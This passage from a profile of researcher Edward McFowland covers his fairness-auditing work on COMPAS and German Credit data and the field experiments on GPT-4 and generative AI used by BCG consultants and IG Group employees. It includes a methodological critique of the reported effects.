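The researchers also compared CBS with two other methods, GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, on 100 data sets that combined COMPAS defendants' characteristics with simulated outcomes and predictions. All four types of CBS identified the group with an artificial bias more accurately than the other methods did, with the greatest advantage for small groups. But when the bias covered the whole protected class, Multiaccuracy Boost did about as well as CBS, and so did GerryFair for one of the two kinds of bias. Both of the other methods find biased groups mainly to correct a model, and the researchers had to modify them for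 the comparison.

In the 2026 journal version, Boxer, McFowland and Neill also report significant biases in a model trained on German Credit, a widely used set of loan records.

### What an audit cannot settle

CBS can apply several definitions of fairness, which often conflict, but it can't determine which one is right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool labels 80 people in A and 20 in B high-risk. In both groups, 60% of those with the label reoffend, compared with 10% of the rest. The tool satisfies sufficiency because the label implies the same risk of reoffending in each group. Yet it wrongly labels 32 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend (64%), compared with 8 of 80 in B (10%).

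The simulations showed the same conflict. When Boxer and colleagues raised a group's true rate of the outcome and its predictions together, the separation scans reported bias and the sufficiency scans did not. This helps explain the COMPAS results for age. Younger defendants reoffended more often (56% compared with 46%), so even a well-calibrated tool would wrongly label more of them.

The choice of definition depends on what matters most. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about false positives, because a wrong label could mean jail before trial, while a judge has good reason to want a label that means the same for everyone. Neill's CV lists a submitted paper with McFowland and N. Menghani that proposes another criterion, "insufficiently justified disparate impact".

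Another problem is that COMPAS researchers can observe new arrests but not all new crimes. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the data will exaggerate that group's reoffending, and a biased tool may look accurate. Adjusting for prior offences can hide the same bias, because past policing affects those records too. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, a 2023 paper by Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, including McFowland, examines how bias in training data carries through to a later fairness audit.

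A scan that finds no bias doesn't prove that a model is fair, either. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) distinguishes finding groups that a model serves badly from certifying that no such groups exist, and CBS does only the first. The COMPAS data, for example, include only 11 Native American defendants, so the scan had little chance of detecting bias against them.

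Boxer and colleagues argue that correcting the model is not always the best response to bias, and that some biases call for wider policy changes.

### Other causal research

McFowland has also worked on cases where researchers can't run an experiment. He developed the correction for errors in machine-predicted variables with Yang, Burtch and Adomavicius. It uses some trees in a random forest to correct for the errors of another, and works best when the trees make different mistakes. The 2018 method for finding regression discontinuities led to a 2023 paper by Jakubowski, Somanchi, McFowland and Neill, which uses the cut-offs found by such a search to correct estimates that adjust only for observed characteristics. With the statistician Cosma Shalizi, McFowland studied peer influence in social networks, where friends may behave alike because they influence each other or because similar people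 become friends. They showed that, under certain models of how networks form, researchers can learn enough about people's hidden similarities from the pattern of friendships to separate the two explanations.

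## Experiments on generative AI at work

Since moving to Harvard, McFowland has worked on field experiments, randomised experiments with real workers or customers in their ordinary setting. The best known is reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper with nine authors. According to the contribution statement published with the 2026 article, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani designed the experiment and led the analysis, while McFowland helped construct the variables and contributed to all the analyses. By then McFowland was an assistant professor and co-led the Data Science & AI Operations Lab at the Harvard institute.

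### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The experiment took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consultancy. It involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. BCG collected the data and passed them to the research team, which included three BCG employees.

The researchers randomly assigned each consultant one of two tasks. One group of 385 had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer 18 questions about it, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The other 373 had to advise a fictional company's chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The tasks were invented but realistic, and good performance counted towards the consultants' bonuses.

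All the consultants first did a similar task without AI, to provide a baseline. For the main task, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The first had no AI, the second had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write effective prompts.

The researchers preregistered the study, recording the design, outcome measures and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. But they didn't mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail in the preregistration, so the frontier is an interpretation of the results, not a prediction that the experiment tested.

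The table gives the group averages from the 2026 article. Quality and coherence are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
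| Brand case: coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

### Better and faster work on the shoe tasks

Across the two AI groups, consultants completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks and reached the last question 25.1% sooner. Their answers scored about 32% higher for quality.

In the 2023 working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported a quality gain of more than 40%. Two graders scored each answer in that version, and three did in the 2026 article. The average score without AI rose from 4.1 in the working paper to 4.4 in the article, and the gain from AI fell from about 1.7 points to 1.4. The figures for completion and speed did not change.

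Either percentage depends heavily on how strict the graders are. The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers, and its grades showed a gain of 1.3 points, almost the same as the human grades. But GPT-4 gave the control group an average of 7.1, so a 1.3-point gain is only 18%.

Graders might also have been rewarding polish, so the researchers adjusted for spelling and grammar mistakes, which made almost no difference. They then had people with experience in footwear design regrade all 18 questions, and the gains were slightly larger. But when design graders rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 14% with training and 12% without. AI seems to have improved full answers more than the ideas in them.

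The 2023 paper also reported that ideas from consultants with AI resembled each other more than ideas from those without it. The main text of the 2026 article omits this finding, though it matters to any firm that wants varied ideas as well as a high average quality.

### Who gained most

Consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the upper half improved by 11%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The 2023 figures were 43% and 17%. Both versions of the paper conclude that AI helps weaker performers most.

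These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because they compare people's scores with AI to their own earlier scores. Suppose two consultants would both normally score 5, but one has a bad day on the baseline task and scores 4, while the other has a good day and scores 6. If AI then brings both up to 6.5, the first appears to improve by 63% and the second by 8%, even though AI helped them equally. The distortion could be large here because the baseline task was a weak guide to skill. With AI access held constant, a consultant who scored one point higher on it scored only 0.17 points higher on the main task.

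A better test would compare consultants who had access to AI with controls who had similar baseline scores. Treatment Effect Subset Scan uses a similar comparison to detect treatment effects that differ between subgroups.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite other studies with conflicting results on who benefits from AI. Among customer support workers, the less skilled gained most. Law students at the bottom of the class improved with AI, while those at the top got worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, AI advice helped the strong performers and tended to harm the weak ones. Even the lower half of the BCG sample would count as highly skilled in most workplaces, so the experiment provides little evidence about novices.

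### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The researchers based the brand case on the kind of problem BCG uses in job interviews, and revised it until GPT-4 struggled with it. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details when given only the instructions and files.

Consultants with AI were correct about 65% of the time, compared with 84% for those without it. The 2026 abstract has the phrase "19% less likely", but 19 is the difference in percentage points, and the relative decrease is about 23%.

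The consultants who took a short course on prompting did worst, and the course may have made them trust GPT-4 more. But the difference between them and the consultants who used GPT-4 without the course is significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be chance.

AI also made the recommendations more persuasive. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, even when they were wrong. A manager who judges a recommendation by how well it reads could therefore be more likely to accept a bad one.

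The institute blames over-reliance on AI. It says GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and some consultants accepted its wrong answer. Both AI groups finished sooner than the controls, which fits this explanation. Consultants were free to reject GPT-4's answer, and most of those with AI still reached the right one.

### How far the result extends

The researchers found the harmful effect in a single case, which they chose because GPT-4 was bad at it. The experiment is good evidence that skilled people can do worse with a tool that gives plausible wrong answers. It can't show how often this happens in consulting, because the researchers didn't draw their tasks at random from consultants' work. The effect might also have been smaller in a case where GPT-4's mistake was easier to spot. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one case is a limitation.

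The claim that the two kinds of work seemed equally hard also has little support. The researchers designed the tasks to be comparably complex, and a survey of 11 senior BCG executives confirmed that they tested important skills, but that does not show that they were equally hard.

GPT-4 is also long out of date. One sign of AI's progress is the share of a set of real freelance projects that an AI agent can complete at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues reported 2.5% for the best agent in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), and Anthropic reported 41.3% on the same index for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The index tests AI working alone, so it doesn't measure whether AI helps or harms the people who use it. But a frontier mapped in 2023 is a poor guide to what to delegate to AI today, and Dell'Acqua and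 colleagues themselves expect tasks to move inside the frontier as models improve.

The claim that the frontier is uneven has held up better than any claim about where it lies. In the brand case, AI improved the writing but led to a worse conclusion in the same assignment. A newer model might solve that case easily and still fail on another that looks no harder.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) models an AI whose reliability varies across tasks in ways users can't see. It treats tasks as points on a line, with the AI reliable near the points it knows and less so in the gaps between them. Suppose there are two gaps, of lengths 1 and 9. The average gap is 5, but a randomly chosen task has a 90% chance of falling in the longer one, so the average gap around a task is 8.2. Users will therefore meet more errors than one would expect from the average gap. The paper is theoretical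 and assumes unevenness, so it adds no evidence that real systems are uneven.

### The GenAI wall

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli and colleagues asked whether AI would let people do someone else's job as well as specialists do, whereas the BCG consultants were doing their own kind of work.

The experiment took place in 2024 with 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading firm. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, they were 12 web analysts, who regularly wrote articles for IG's website; 26 marketing specialists, who did related work; and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Each participant outlined an article about investing and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tool.

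IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5, according to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026). The average scores were:

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

AI removed the gap in outlining. It also brought the marketing specialists' articles level with the web analysts', but it did nothing for the technology specialists, who scored about 3.4 with or without it. (Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI. Either way, the difference is negligible.)

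With AI, outlining took an average of 23 minutes instead of 63, and writing took 22 minutes instead of 87. For the technology specialists, then, the benefit of AI in writing may have been speed rather than quality.

### Why the technology specialists fell behind

The researchers interviewed participants to find out what had gone wrong. Candelon and Bojinov report that technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse by treating the articles like technical documentation. They cut marketing language and calls to action, and made the text too short to rank well in search engines. One data scientist, who admitted not understanding the AI's suggestions, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

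But Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists simply copied and pasted the AI's text. Bojinov gave a similar explanation to Charter, a publication about the workplace, saying that people who don't understand a subject perform "at the baseline of the model". If the technology specialists instead spoiled good drafts, a firm could get better articles by telling them to edit less. If they left mediocre drafts alone, they would need to learn marketing or hand the drafts to someone who knew it. Grading the AI's unedited articles alongside the others would show which explanation is right.

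Candelon and Bojinov also say that writing the article fell outside the jagged frontier. This stretches the term, because in the BCG experiment AI made people's work worse on tasks outside the frontier. At IG, AI barely changed the technology specialists' scores, and it helped marketing specialists match the web analysts on the same task, so whether AI helps seems to depend on the user as well as the task.

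### Limits of the IG experiment

The sample was very small. If half of each group had AI, the study compared 13 marketing specialists with six web analysts. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error for the difference between those two averages would be about half a point, roughly as large as the gap between web analysts and technology specialists that the researchers call a wall. The similar scores of the marketing specialists and web analysts are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally good.

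The researchers also randomly assigned only the AI tool, since they couldn't randomly assign people to be marketers or developers. These groups may differ in writing ability, interest in the task or willingness to follow a house style. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap that the researchers attribute to "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's expertise is from what the task requires.

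Outlining and writing were likewise only one example each of planning and carrying out work. Charter asks whether the results would hold if engineers, product managers and marketers each built a software feature with AI. The results might well differ, because a novice can check the AI's work by seeing whether the software runs, but has no similar way to check an article about investing.

Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. If a tool can write an article that needs no editing before publication, a user's lack of marketing knowledge will matter much less, as long as the user doesn't change the article.

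### Juniors as teachers

Firms often expect junior staff to teach their seniors about new technology. *Novice Risk Work* (2025), which Katherine Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management led and McFowland co-authored, questions whether this works for generative AI. The researchers interviewed 78 junior consultants who had recently used GPT-4 in the BCG experiment, and asked how they would deal with risks that might worry their managers. The juniors tended to suggest changes to people's habits or to individual projects, whereas experts would also have changed how the firm designed and deployed the system. Their advice often reflected a shallow understanding of what the technology could do. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, when almost everyone was new to these tools, and covered what the juniors would recommend, not the results of any actual coaching.

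### McFowland's public statements on AI

Discussing generative AI in the IG experiment, McFowland told Rand that marketing specialists "can more effectively find the information they need" and use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. McFowland thinks people further from the field either don't understand enough of the information or lack the skills to use it.

McFowland is fairly optimistic about people with relevant expertise, saying that for them "there are settings where AI can now allow you" to match the quality of someone with years of practice in the job. This fits the marketing specialists' results.

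McFowland also suggested that AI closed the gap in outlining but not in writing because outlining follows a template and technology specialists are used to structured thinking, while writing is looser and more creative. The scores without AI give this explanation little support. Technology specialists were no better at outlining than marketing specialists and much worse than web analysts, so structured thinking didn't help them much on its own. It may have helped them use the AI's suggestions, but the simpler explanation is that AI is good at filling in templates.

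McFowland's co-authors have made broader claims in public. Bojinov told Charter that people would no longer need to make a career of search engine optimisation and would do better as more general marketers. Vendraminelli told Harvard Business Review that no technology can substitute for expertise. Neither claim should be attributed to McFowland.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes the conversation about generative AI in large companies with Bratin Saha and Bojinov as a discussion of the technology's "radical potential" and "seismic impact on businesses". The institute's introduction doesn't attribute these or any other opinions to McFowland.
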